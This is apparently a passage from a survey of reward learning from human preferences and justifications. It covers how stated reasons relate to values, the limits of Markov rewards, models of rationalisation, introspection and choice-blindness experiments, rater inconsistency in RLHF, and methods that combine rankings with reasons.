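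People also leave reasons out of their justifications. Someone who vacuums early because there will be no time later is also doing it because the house needs cleaning today, but may mention only the lack of time. Captain Sullenberger, who landed an airliner safely after its engines lost all thrust, said afterwards that he had not been thinking about the potential loss of life. A learner that assumed the most frequently mentioned features were the most valued could fail to learn that the passengers' lives mattered.

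When a person ranks one run of a robot above another, both the robot's act and the person's choice need explaining. Suppose the robot broke a door in the higher-ranked run, and the person's justification is "There was a fire." That gives a reason for breaking the door, but the designer cannot learn from it what the robot's policy responded to, and it may not be what moved the person to rank that run higher.

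### The roles of a cited feature

A feature that someone mentions can play at least six roles. The table illustrates each with the example of the robot outside the closed room.

| Role | Example | What it implies about the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Valued end | "The person got out unharmed" | The feature has a weight of its own |
| Means | "It opened a way out" | The feature leads to something valued; its own weight may be zero or negative |
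| Permitting condition | "There was a fire" | No weight; the feature changes what the act achieves or whether an objection to it applies |
| Rule or promise | "It had promised to check on him" | No weight for the promise alone, but possibly one for keeping or breaking it |
| Excuse | "It couldn't have known the room was empty" | No weight for the robot's ignorance; the bad outcome keeps its negative weight |
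| Rationalisation | "There was a fire", from someone who just enjoyed watching the door break | This choice is no evidence about the weight of the cited feature |

The same words can play different roles, so a designer cannot tell the role from the sentence alone. Someone who enjoys looking at a fire in a fireplace may even value it as an end.

A formula shows how a permitting condition can decide a choice without having any weight. Let x be 1 if there is a fire and 0 otherwise, and write u, d and f for the weights of an unharmed person, a broken door and a fire, as before. Breaking the door secures the person's safety only if there is a fire, so

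gain from breaking the door = ux + d

With u = 10 and d = −2, the gain is 8 during a fire and −2 otherwise. The fire's own weight, f, again cancels. The fire matters because it makes the person's safety depend on whether the robot breaks the door. It never improves a run. It lowers the return from 10 to 0 if the robot leaves the door alone, and doesn't change the return if the robot breaks it.

A fact that favours an act is often a problem that the act solves. Illness is a reason to take medicine, but that doesn't make illness good. The encyclopedia describes an account on which a reason is a fact that helps explain why an act would achieve something the agent desires. The fire is a reason in this sense, although nobody desires it.

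The philosopher Jonathan Dancy would separate the fire from the reason itself. In *ethics without principles*, an interview with 3:AM, he describes an enabler as a feature that lets another feature make an act wrong without itself counting against the act. A Harvard course handout, *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013), describes his wider scheme, in which a favourer counts for an act, an enabler makes another fact a reason, and a disabler stops a fact from being a reason. An intensifier strengthens a reason and an attenuator weakens it. In the fire example, the favourer is the fact that someone is in the room, and the fire is the enabler.

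If there were a 50% chance that a neighbour would otherwise rescue the person, breaking the door would gain only 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3. The fact that nobody else is near raises the gain to 8, so it is an intensifier, and its weight is also zero.

Critics reply that the fire is part of the reason, and that the full reason is that someone is in a burning room. The reward is the same on either view, because a designer who accepts the critics' view must still not reward the robot for states in which someone is in a burning room.

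Two tests help to tell the roles apart. The causal test described earlier changes one feature and holds its effects fixed. It gives zero for both the fire and an irrelevant feature such as the door's colour, so it cannot distinguish them. In the second test, the designer removes the feature from both runs and lets the consequences follow. Removing the fire reverses the person's preference from breaking the door to leaving it alone, while changing the door's colour in both runs would not affect the preference. If the person had only enjoyed watching the door break, removing the fire would not change their choice either, unless they needed the fire as a pretext.

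Even a justification that cites a permitting condition can be evidence about value, because people rarely need to justify an act that has no drawback. The remark about the fire therefore suggests that breaking a door is normally bad, which fits d = −2.

Excuses are informative in the same way. Suppose the robot breaks the door during a fire and finds the room empty. The outcome is 2 worse than if it had left the door alone, but if there was a 50% chance that someone was inside, breaking the door was the right decision. Saying "it couldn't have known" defends the decision while conceding that the outcome was bad. A rater who judges by outcomes will rank the run below one with an intact door, while a rater who judges by blame may rank the two equally. A learner that treats both rankings as judgements of outcomes would infer from the second that breaking the door doesn't lower the reward.

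A justification may also show only that an act was acceptable, not that it was best. The encyclopedia's example is a joke that is funny but would embarrass someone. If neither consideration defeats the other, telling the joke is permitted but not required. Saying that an act was allowed is therefore not a reason to assign it a higher return than its alternatives.

Rules raise a further problem, because some philosophers hold that certain moral reasons silence competing reasons instead of outweighing them. A designer could try to imitate this with a very large penalty. If all other considerations in a run add up to at most 100, a penalty of 101 for breaking the rule always outweighs them when outcomes are certain. But if an act has a 1% chance of breaking the rule, the expected penalty is only 1.01, and a modest benefit outweighs it. This is a mistake only if the person wants the rule to cover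 risks as well.

### Self-defence

Suppose someone injures an attacker and says "he attacked me". If the injury was minor and the attack would have killed the defender, the attack is a permitting condition, like the fire, and ordinary weights on the two harms account for the judgement.

The case is harder if the harms are equal. If every serious injury has a weight of −10, a defender who can escape serious injury only by seriously injuring two attackers would cause a loss of 20 to prevent a loss of 10, so the robot would rank defence below surrender. Many people would rank defence higher. To match their ranking, the robot must count an attacker's injury for less than half as much as the defender's. The attack is then an attenuator in Dancy's terms, because it reduces the weight of a harm, but it is still not something to be valued.

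A reward function can express this only if the state records who attacked whom. Otherwise, an injured attacker and an injured bystander look the same once the fight is over.

The phrase "there was no other way" refers to the options the agent did not take, which may also be missing. If the defender could have run away, a state reward handles the decision correctly, because running away has a higher return than injuring the attackers. But two clips of the same injuries get the same return even if escape was possible in only one. A rater who judges by regret would prefer the clip without an escape route.

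### Promises, punishment and other reasons from the past

Promises are a more precise example of what a state reward can leave out. Suppose that on Monday a care robot can either promise to visit Ann on Tuesday or say nothing. On Tuesday, it can either visit Ann or tidy the ward. A person wants the robot to visit Ann if it promised to, and to tidy the ward otherwise.

Write p and n for the rewards of promising and not promising, and g and t for the rewards of visiting and tidying. If nothing in Tuesday's state records the promise, the person's two preferences require

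p + g > p + t, so g > t

n + t > n + g, so t > g

No numbers satisfy both. Discounting Tuesday's reward makes no difference, because it shrinks g and t equally.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) uses an ordering of this shape in a proof about what rewards can express. A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. The environment in the proof has two states and two actions, and the good trajectories are those that use each action exactly once. No Markov reward gives both good trajectories a higher return than both bad ones. The paper does not discuss promises, but "do the second thing only if you did the first" has the same structure.

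They prove similar results for tasks defined as a set of acceptable policies or as an ordering of policies. One example is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If the state records only the robot's position, no Markov reward ranks the four policies that obey this rule above all others.

Some of their counterexamples matter less in practice. In one, the reward must distinguish two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses this case and stresses that the limits apply to rewards that are Markov in the same state space used to describe the environment. A designer who can add the promise to the state avoids the contradiction.

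But there is more than one way to add it. Suppose a visit costs 2 because it takes the robot away from the ward. The designer could penalise a broken promise by 5 or reward a kept one by 5:

| Behaviour | Return if a broken promise costs 5 | Return if a kept promise earns 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Promise and visit | −2 | 3 |
| Promise and tidy | −5 | 0 |
| No promise, visit | −2 | −2 |
| No promise, tidy | 0 | 0 |

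Both versions fit the person's two preferences and the justification "I promised". But under the second, the robot gains 3 from every promise it makes and keeps, so it has an incentive to make promises that nobody needs. Asking the person to compare "promise and visit" with "no promise, tidy" would distinguish the two versions.

Promises can depend on further conditions. Dancy argues that a promise made under duress gives no reason at all to keep it, so the state must record duress too. He suggests that the list of such conditions might go on indefinitely, but according to the Harvard handout, it is hard to think of more than three or four in any of his cases. This disagreement matters to a designer because four yes-or-no conditions give a manageable 16 versions of each state, while an open-ended list could never be complete. Recording the whole past instead would avoid having to choose the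 conditions, but just 20 two-way choices produce more than a million possible histories.

Punishment has the same structure as a promise. If a person wants the guilty punished and the innocent left free, a reward that depends only on who is in prison cannot represent that preference. The justification "he stole the money" is also ambiguous. If the person supports punishment only because it deters theft, punishment is a means, and the prisoner's suffering keeps its negative weight. If the person thinks thieves deserve to suffer, the combination of guilt and punishment has a positive weight of its own. One way to distinguish these views is to ask about a punishment that nobody else will hear of and that cannot affect the thief's later behaviour. It has no deterrent value, but someone who thinks thieves deserve to suffer may still favour it.

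Some reasons refer only to the act itself, such as "that would be lying". A reward that depends only on states cannot capture these reasons unless the next state records that a lie took place. A reward that also depends on the action can penalise lying directly, but it still cannot express a rule that relates one action to an earlier one.

Abel and colleagues provide a way to check for such problems. Each preference between two trajectories gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and a linear program can efficiently determine whether any reward function satisfies all the inequalities. A designer could run this check on a person's rankings. If no reward function fits, either the person made a mistake or they based their rankings on something that the state does not record. Justifications would then help the designer look for the missing feature, and "I promised" would identify it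 directly.

They also tested random tasks in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly all the settings they tried, some sets of acceptable policies had no matching reward. The share of sets with a matching reward fell as the policies in each set became less alike. Because the tasks were random, the results do not show how often this limit applies to human values.

A reward with several dimensions may express what a single number cannot. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that any set of deterministic policies can be characterised by some multidimensional Markov reward. It leaves preferences between trajectories to future work.

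### Choosing only what one can justify

The justifications discussed so far have been honest, if incomplete, accounts of what favours an act. But people may also look for a justification because they need one. *Rationalization* (Cherepanov, Feddersen and Sandroni, 2013) models a person, Dee, who has a fixed order of preference and a set of rationales. A rationale is a story that makes some options better than others. Dee can justify an option if it ranks above every available alternative under at least one rationale she accepts. She then chooses the option she likes best among those she can justify.

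In their example, Dee likes going to a movie best, working second and visiting a relative in hospital least. She accepts two stories. In one, her work is pressing, so working is best. In the other, her work can wait, so visiting her relative is best, followed by the movie and then work.

| Options | Best if work is pressing | Best if work can wait | What Dee does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work, movie | Work | Movie | Goes to the movie |
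| Work, movie, hospital | Work | Hospital | Works |

When the hospital visit becomes possible, Dee switches from the movie to work, although she doesn't choose the visit. She can no longer justify the movie, because the only rationale that ranks it above work also ranks the visit above both. A learner that assigns each option a fixed return can only treat the switch as a mistake.

An observer who sees only these two choices, and assumes that Dee follows the model, can infer some of her preferences:

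1. Dee chose work from the three options, so she could justify work there.
2. A story that ranks work above both alternatives also ranks it above the movie alone. Dee could therefore justify work in the two-way choice as well.
3. She chose the movie in that two-way choice, so she prefers the movie to work.
4. She didn't choose the movie from the three options, although she prefers it to work. She therefore could not justify it there.

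The choices do not show how much she likes visiting the hospital, because she might like it best but have no story that justifies it.

If someone asks Dee why she stayed at work, she can say that her work is pressing. This justification made a difference, because without it she would have gone to the hospital. But it did not make her prefer work to the hospital, and she would have ignored it if the movie had been the only alternative. It was a permitting condition for her choice. It would be a rationalisation in the stricter sense only if it had made no difference to what she did.

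Justifications can still help a learner because they show what a person can justify. If Dee says that people should help the needy, an observer may assume that she could justify a small donation. Cherepanov and colleagues call this kind of premise a permissibility assumption. If Dee then keeps her money, the observer can infer that she prefers keeping it.

Such assumptions can reverse a conclusion. Cherepanov and colleagues discuss an experiment from 1979 in which people chose whether to watch a movie alone or with someone in a wheelchair. When both screens showed the same movie, people mostly joined the other person. When the movies differed, they mostly watched alone. To see what this could reveal, suppose one person makes the following choices:

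- Between movie 1 alone and movie 1 with company, they choose company.
- Between movie 2 alone and movie 1 with company, they choose movie 2.
- Between movie 1 alone and movie 2 alone, they choose movie 1.
- With all three options available, they choose movie 2 alone.

Under the model, this person prefers movie 1 to movie 2, so a preference for movie 2 was not why they sat alone. This alone does not show that they wanted to avoid the person in the wheelchair. If they could have justified joining that person when the movies differed, they preferred not to, but if they could have justified sitting alone when the movies were the same, they preferred company. The choices fit both assumptions, even though the conclusions are opposite. The original experiment did not offer all three options together.

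The theory also cannot be refuted with only three alternatives, because it can accommodate any pattern of choices among them. Under the theory, perfectly consistent choices are not evidence of a person's preferences without further assumptions, because the person's rationales might have determined every choice. This case resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's planner that ignores the reward. Cherepanov and colleagues respond by favouring models that use no more constraints than the choices require, which restores the usual inference that people prefer what they consistently choose.

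They also point out cases that the model cannot handle. The model assumes that if someone can justify an option among many alternatives, they can also justify it among fewer of those alternatives. Killing fits this assumption, since someone might be able to justify it if the only alternative is to die, but not if another action would avoid any death. Politeness can violate it. A guest may feel entitled to the second most comfortable chair while the best one is free, but not once someone removes the best one, because the second is then the most comfortable chair left.

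If raters need to justify their rankings, the rankings in the fire example may not show whether a rater wants to save the person inside or just likes broken doors. Earlier, the comparison without a fire ruled out an agent that likes broken doors and is indifferent to the person. But if a rater with those values can justify breaking a door only in a fire, they would rank the intact door higher in the quiet building and the broken door higher during the fire, just as someone who wants to save the person would. Both raters would also give the same justification, "there was a fire".

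### Changing one's values to fit a past choice

Dee's preferences stay fixed while she looks for a story. *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization* (Eyster, Li and Ridout, 2022) instead models people who adapt their preferences to make an earlier choice look right. In its example, Bob pays $100 for a ticket to a basketball game 60 miles away. He drives to the game despite a snowstorm, but would have stayed at home if the ticket had been free.

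The model gives Bob his true values, u, and a set of other values that he could plausibly adopt, called rationales. After learning about the storm, he chooses an action and a rationale v to maximise

(1 − λ) × u + λ × (v − v\*)

Here u is what the whole course of action is worth under his true values, and v is what it is worth under the rationale. The value v\* is the highest he could have achieved under that rationale with hindsight, including by not buying the ticket. The difference v − v\* is zero if his past and present actions look right and negative if they look like a mistake. The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much he cares about looking right to himself.

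The game is really worth 180 to Bob, driving through snow is worth −200, and each dollar is worth 1. He can persuade himself that the game is worth anything from 0 to 400.

| | Stay at home | Drive to the game |
|---|---|---|
| Worth under his true values | −100 | 180 − 200 − 100 = −120 |
| Value of the game that best justifies his actions | 300 or less | 300 or more |
| Remaining regret, v − v\* | −100 | 0 |
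| Total if λ = 0.1 | −100 | −108 |
| Total if λ = 0.25 | −100 | −90 |

If he stays at home, he cannot justify having wasted the $100. If he goes, he can tell himself that the game is worth at least $300, and by that valuation buying the ticket was not a mistake, even in a snowstorm. He drives if λ is greater than 1/6.

An observer who ignores this motive would overestimate how much Bob likes basketball. The observer would infer from his drive through the snow that the game is worth more than 200 to him. If Bob reports the value that justifies his trip, he will say at least 300. Both figures are above the true value of 180, and the stated one is further off. Bob's behaviour with a free ticket would be better evidence, because he would then have no purchase to defend and would stay at home.

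The model predicts this distortion only when plausible values could justify the earlier choice. Suppose Bob spent the $100 on a financial contract that would lose him another $20 if he used it in a snowstorm. More money is better under every rationale, so he cannot make the purchase look right, and he lets the contract expire. The model also predicts no distortion if he loses the $100 through an unexpectedly high utility bill, since he made no choice that he needs to justify.

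Eyster and colleagues prove that an observer can infer both a person's true values and their available rationales from their choices, up to scale. The proof assumes that the person follows the model and that the observer knows what they would choose from many menus of gambles in each possible situation. A set of rankings and comments contains far less information, so the designer would have to decide which rationales are plausible. That decision affects the model's predictions. For example, if Bob could adopt a rationale under which nothing makes any difference, he would never feel regret, and the model would predict that he acts on his true values.

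The theory may also apply to the raters. It predicts that people who face the same decision repeatedly will respond too little to new information, because changing their answer would mean admitting an earlier mistake. A rater who ranked a run too highly might then defend that judgement in later comparisons and adjust their reasons to match. The standard loss counts every comparison as separate evidence, so a learner could become more confident in the mistaken judgement each time the rater defended it.

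## Whether people's stated reasons match what moves their choices

The stories of Dee and Bob show how a person's stated reasons could differ from what moved them. Experiments are needed to find out how often this happens, and psychologists have disagreed about it for half a century.

### Experiments in which people named the wrong cause

The classic evidence that people can misreport the reasons for their choices comes from Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. They asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings and explain their choice. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

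In their other studies, the researchers similarly changed one part of a situation for some people, measured the effect on the group, and compared it with what people reported.

- Students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", then named a detergent, among other things. Learning the related pairs doubled the frequency of the target answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. Students almost never cited the pairs as a reason. They said, for instance, that their mother used Tide.
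- Students watched a teacher act either warmly or coldly. Those who saw the cold version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms irritating, and said that this had made them like him less. In fact, their dislike of him had lowered those ratings.
- Students read a scene from a novel, with or without a passage about a messy crib. The passage had no detectable effect on the scene's emotional impact, but 86% of those who read it said that it had increased the impact.

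In the last study, students who had not read the passage predicted almost exactly the effect that the others reported. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their responses by judging which causes are plausible, not by observing their own mental processes. On this account, a report will be accurate if the real cause is noticeable and plausible.

The studies show that people can be badly wrong about what influenced their choices, but not how often. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they mostly chose situations where they expected errors, although they add that their own predictions of what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

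*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article, also disputes the usual reading of the stocking study, arguing that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself. A shopper might correctly remember comparing the fabrics and finding the last pair smoothest, without knowing that its position made it seem smoother. On this account, the shopper's introspection can be accurate, but a designer would still be wrong to conclude from the explanation that the chosen fabric was smoother.

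### Defending a choice one did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 13% of the swaps at once, and no more than 26% including later reports.

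Independent raters found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between explanations of swapped and unswapped faces. In some explanations, participants cited features that only the rejected face had, which could not have caused their choice. In others, they described the face they had originally chosen, for example mentioning a smile when the face in their hand was solemn.

Later studies found similar effects. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* reports that participants in Singapore noticed 16.9% of the swaps at once in a computerised version of the task. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) instead changed people's own ratings of faces by three points on a ten-point scale, and participants missed nearly 41% of the changes.

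These results could partly reflect participants' reluctance to speak up. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews after the original experiment had ruled this out. But *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reported detection rates among adolescents of about 10% during the task and more than 50% afterwards.

*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct challenge. In its first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer, and in 8 of 30 trials the computer then showed them the picture they had not chosen. Participants reported 56% of these swaps during the task. After the researchers explained the trick, participants identified 84% of the swapped pairs on a sheet that showed every pair, averaging fewer than one false alarm each. The ten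 people who had reported nothing during the task later identified an average of 6.7 of their 8 swaps. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing them.

Identifying a swap afterwards does not prove that someone noticed it at the time, because they may remember which picture they preferred. But 30 of the 41 participants mentioned the swaps before the researchers explained them. Participants' pupils, which widen with surprise, also widened more for swapped pictures than unswapped ones, even when participants did not report the swap. The task gave people five seconds to look at each picture before explaining their choice, so it may have made swaps easier to notice than the card trick did. The results show that not reporting a swap is poor evidence that someone missed it, but they do not show that most participants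 in 2005 were aware of the swaps.

The designer ends up with a fluent reason for a choice the person never made, whether or not the person notices. If people do notice, the interface could offer a simple remedy, a button for "this is not what I chose".

### Reported weights and weights estimated from choices

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested how well US participants could report the importance of features they were deliberately comparing, which the earlier experiments did not measure. Each person made 100 choices between two homes or two films described by nine features, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Afterwards, they reported how much each feature had mattered and how they had combined the features. The researchers compared these answers with the weights and method that best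 explained the person's choices.

| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and estimated weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used only one feature | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Average correlation for observers | 0.63 | not tested | 0.32 |
| People who reported their method correctly (17% expected by chance) | 35% | 36% | 47% |

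The observers were other participants. Each saw one person's choices and earned more money for describing that person's weights and method more accurately. If people inferred their weights from their own choices, or relied on common beliefs about what matters in a home, the observers should have been just as accurate. Morris and colleagues think introspection is the most likely explanation for the gap, but acknowledge that people may also know things about their own tastes that an observer does not. Two findings count against this alternative. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they were demographically similar to the person they described.

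The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the average correlation for homes. Their mean prediction was 0.44, and only three predicted 0.80 or higher.

The results on how people combine features are less encouraging. Only 40% of participants used a weighted sum with graded weights and feature values. The others simplified, for example by choosing on one feature alone or by giving every feature they considered the same weight. Someone who always takes the larger home may still care about the kitchen, but a learner that assumes a weighted sum would infer that the kitchen hardly matters to them. Most participants also failed to report correctly how they combined features.

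Accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. None of the personal characteristics the researchers measured reliably predicted it, and neither did questionnaires about self-insight, so a designer cannot select reliable raters by asking how well they know themselves.

Even an accurately reported weight may belong to a means, as when someone avoids traffic only so that they can sleep.

### Why the experiments disagree

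Nisbett and Wilson's conditions for accurate reports explain much of the difference. The features in the home and film studies were labelled, visible and obviously relevant. The order of the stockings was also visible, but it was not a plausible reason to prefer one pair. Both sets of results are therefore compatible with people being good at reporting the features they meant to compare and bad at detecting influences they would not expect.

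The observers' results are harder to reconcile with the stronger claim that accurate reports come only from theories about plausible causes. If observers share those theories and also see the choices, they should not do so much worse.

Practice and attention may also matter. Participants in the home and film studies made 100 similar choices, waited at least seven seconds before each, and knew from the start to pay attention to how they chose. People in the stocking study made a single choice without that instruction.

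The two approaches also measure different things. One measures the effect of position on a group, which does not show which individuals were influenced. Someone who would have picked the same stockings wherever they were placed was right to say that position had no influence. The other estimates weights for each individual, but the estimates depend on a model that assumes people keep the same weights and method throughout.

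A person ranking videos of a robot falls between the two cases. They may know that they were watching for damage to the door, but nobody gives them a table of features. They are unlikely to report that they favored the second video because they saw it last. A designer can test for this effect by varying the order of the videos. The designer can also check the reported weights against a series of choices in which the relevant features vary separately.

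### Whether an invented reason can still be useful

A reason may have played no part in a choice and still identify something worth valuing. The psychologist Fiery Cushman makes a case for this in *Rationalization is rational* (2020). Its main steps are:

1. Instinct, habit and social norms guide much of what people do, without any calculation of which action best serves their goals.
2. Evolution, experience and culture have shaped these influences, so the resulting behaviour often suits the circumstances.
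3. By asking which beliefs and desires would have made an action sensible, a person can recover some of the information behind it.
4. If the person adopts those beliefs and desires, they can use that information when they reason about new situations.

Cushman calls the result a useful fiction. It is a fiction because reasoning did not produce the action. He compares the process to inverse reinforcement learning, except that the person infers a reward function from their own behaviour.

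Suppose a rater recoils from a video of a robot carrying boiling water past a child, and ranks it last. When asked why, they say the child could have been scalded. This may be a rationalisation they came up with only after ranking the video, but a learner that gives scalding a negative weight would still be right.

The argument depends on the hidden cause being a good guide. A preference for whatever is on the right contains no information about stockings, so explaining the choice by their texture would only mislead. Even when the cause is a good guide, many combinations of beliefs and desires could explain the same action, a problem Armstrong and Mindermann raise for any observer. People also explain themselves to an audience, and may choose the explanation that makes them look best rather than the one that captures why the action worked.

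It is also unclear how firmly people adopt an invented reason. In the Singapore study, preferences shifted towards the face that participants believed they had chosen, but *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* found that the shift lasted minutes, not days or weeks. When Sagana and colleagues told participants that some ratings had been changed and asked them to recall the originals, participants gave the altered rating in only 3% of trials.

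### Preferences that form when someone asks

People may also have had no preference before they were asked for one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply this concern to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training language models on people's judgements. They distinguish settled preferences from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems important at the time, and from non-attitudes, which are answers from people who have no opinion.

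The researchers looked for inconsistent ratings in two datasets. In PRISM, where people score a language model's answers, they found 44 cases where the same person gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as errors such as careless reading, and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person rated a routine greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model.

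These shares describe only the inconsistent cases. The classification also relied partly on content, so it is unsurprising that inconsistent ratings of generic content were classified as non-attitudes.

In PluriHarms, people rate how harmful a request is. For three pairs of requests that the researchers judged to mean the same thing, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another.

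Inconsistent raters also gave lower harm scores, by about 13 points on average. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the result in one direction. But the scale may explain some of the link between inconsistency and lower scores, because a person who scores every request between 90 and 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers leave open whether excluding or down-weighting inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

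Inconsistent choices can still help a learner estimate how strong a preference is, if the person is weighing considerations they care about. But if the choice depends on which answer appears first, the reward model attributes the effect of that order to the answers themselves. Models with extra parameters for each rater or item could correct for some of these effects, but Ghafouri and colleagues reply that a better noise model cannot recover a preference the person never had.

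A reason can therefore be accurate without reliably predicting later choices. The person who rated the answer about Kanye West might have found it balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. Both reasons could be true, but the designer could not use either to predict how the person will judge the next neutral answer.

### Designers' reasons for close decisions

Explanations might help show whether disagreement reflects noise or different tastes. In *DesignPref*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025) asked 20 professional designers to each compare 600 pairs of mobile app screens. On average, two designers agreed on the better screen only 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices.

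Thirteen of the designers then wrote 1,378 reasons for their choices on 106 pairs where the vote had split 55% to 45% or closer. A language model grouped the reasons into themes. Some designers wanted sparse screens, while others wanted more information in view. Some found light colours trustworthy, while others found dark ones more expensive-looking. They also disagreed about decorative images and whether one button should dominate the screen.

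Individual designers may have clear preferences even when the group's vote is close. Models trained on one designer's choices predicted that designer's choices better than models trained on 20 times as many choices from the whole group, so at least part of the disagreement reflects consistent individual tastes. Pooling the designers' reasons could hide these tastes. If half the designers give a dark background a weight of +2 and half give it −2, the average is zero even though everyone cares about the background.

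The reasons are weaker evidence of what caused the original choices. The designers wrote them in a later session, with their earlier choices on display. As in the choice-blindness experiments, someone who had forgotten their reason, or changed their mind, could still write a plausible defence of the choice in front of them. A better test would estimate each designer's weights for features such as darkness and density from their 600 choices, and compare those weights with the reasons the designer gave.

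### Reasons that change the judgement

Showing someone a reason can also change the judgement that a designer wants to measure. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) took 100 common-sense questions, each with one correct and one wrong answer, and had a language model write arguments for and against each answer. People rated the answers' plausibility from 1 to 5. The table shows how the average ratings differed from those made without arguments. The first figure in each cell is for questions about social situations, and the second is for general common sense.

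| Arguments shown | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| For the answer | −0.26, −0.44 | +0.47, +0.45 |
| Against the answer | −1.39, −1.08 | −0.49, −0.45 |
| Both | −0.75, −0.65 | +0.05, −0.17 |

Arguments against an answer consistently made it seem less plausible. Arguments in favour made wrong answers seem more plausible but correct answers less plausible, and these effects almost cancelled out. Palta and colleagues suggest that readers may take an argument for an obvious answer as a sign that the answer is not so obvious.

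The comparison has weaknesses. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, and the effect of favourable arguments on ratings of the social questions was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The experiment also concerned plausibility, and people may defend their values more firmly than their guesses about what will happen. Even so, the large effect of opposing arguments is a good reason to collect a person's ranking before showing them any machine-written reasons. If the interface suggests a reason first and the person accepts it, their agreement may show only that the suggestion was persuasive.

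### What a lie about values could reveal

Some stated reasons are deliberate lies, and these may be informative too. In *Using lying to detect human values*, Stuart Armstrong observes that people can often tell when someone claims to hold a value that they don't. He finds this puzzling because his work with Mindermann implies that nobody can deduce an irrational person's values from behaviour alone.

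Armstrong's explanation is that people use the model they have of their own values to interpret others. These models are similar from person to person, so people tend to agree about what others want. A person's own values therefore feel like facts to them, and lying about those values produces the same hesitation and grimaces as lying about facts. Armstrong proposes training an AI system to detect lies about facts and then applying it to what people say about their values. If the system detects a lie when someone claims to care about a colleague's welfare, the claim becomes evidence that they do not.

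Detecting lies about values requires that people know their values well enough to lie about them, and that their lies leave signs a detector can recognise. Armstrong also assumes that lies about values resemble lies about facts, and calls this a normative assumption. Without it, success at detecting factual lies would be no evidence of the detector's accuracy on values.

The detector would also have to be very accurate, because most statements about values may be sincere. Suppose 100 of 1,000 statements are lies, and the detector correctly classifies 80% of each kind. It flags 80 lies and 180 sincere statements, so fewer than a third of the flagged statements are lies.

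A more basic problem, raised by a commenter on Armstrong's post, is that people who claim values they plainly lack often believe what they say and overlook their own behaviour to the contrary. A lie detector would not flag their claims, or the reasons given by participants in a choice-blindness experiment who sincerely believed they had chosen the face in their hand. It might flag participants who noticed the swap and made up a reason anyway, but independent raters in the 2005 experiment could not tell explanations of swapped faces from explanations of real choices by their emotion, detail or certainty.

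Another commenter points out that "I value animals more than economic growth" would be more informative than "I value animals", which conveys little. Almost anyone could sincerely say that they value animals, so even a perfect lie detector could not show how much weight a speaker gives to them.

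## Methods that learn from rankings and reasons together

When a person ranks two runs of a robot and gives a reason, the standard loss uses only the ranking. A designer can also use the reason to change how strongly the comparison counts, to assign credit to particular features, or to give the reward model something extra to predict. When the judge is a language model, the designer can also check the reasons it writes against human reasons.

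Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a common framework for different kinds of feedback. They treat any feedback as a choice c from a set of options, each of which stands for a trajectory τ(c). The person is more likely to choose options that stand for trajectories with a high return:

P(c) = e^βR(τ(c)) / Σ e^βR(τ(c′))

The sum is over every option c′ the person could have chosen, and β measures how reliably they choose well. If the options are two trajectories and β is 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. A demonstration is a choice among all the trajectories the person could have performed.

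A designer can treat a reason as a choice among sentences, but must then specify which trajectory each sentence stands for. "Keep further from the stove" could stand for the same run with more space around the stove. It is much less clear what "there was a fire" stands for. If the designer takes it to mean a run with more fire in it, the formula implies that the person likes fires.

### Using a reason to set the strength of a preference

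Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, in *Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications*, use safety reasons to strengthen preferences. They presented their method, DROPJ, at a conference in 2026 and tested it on a simulated racing car. It works as follows:

1. The researchers record 600 drives without rewards and use them to train a world model, a neural network that predicts what the car's camera will show after each action.
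2. A person drives inside this learned simulation for about five minutes and sometimes leaves the road on purpose.
3. The person looks at 500 pairs of clips from these drives and says whether each clip is safe. If both are safe, they also say which one they prefer.
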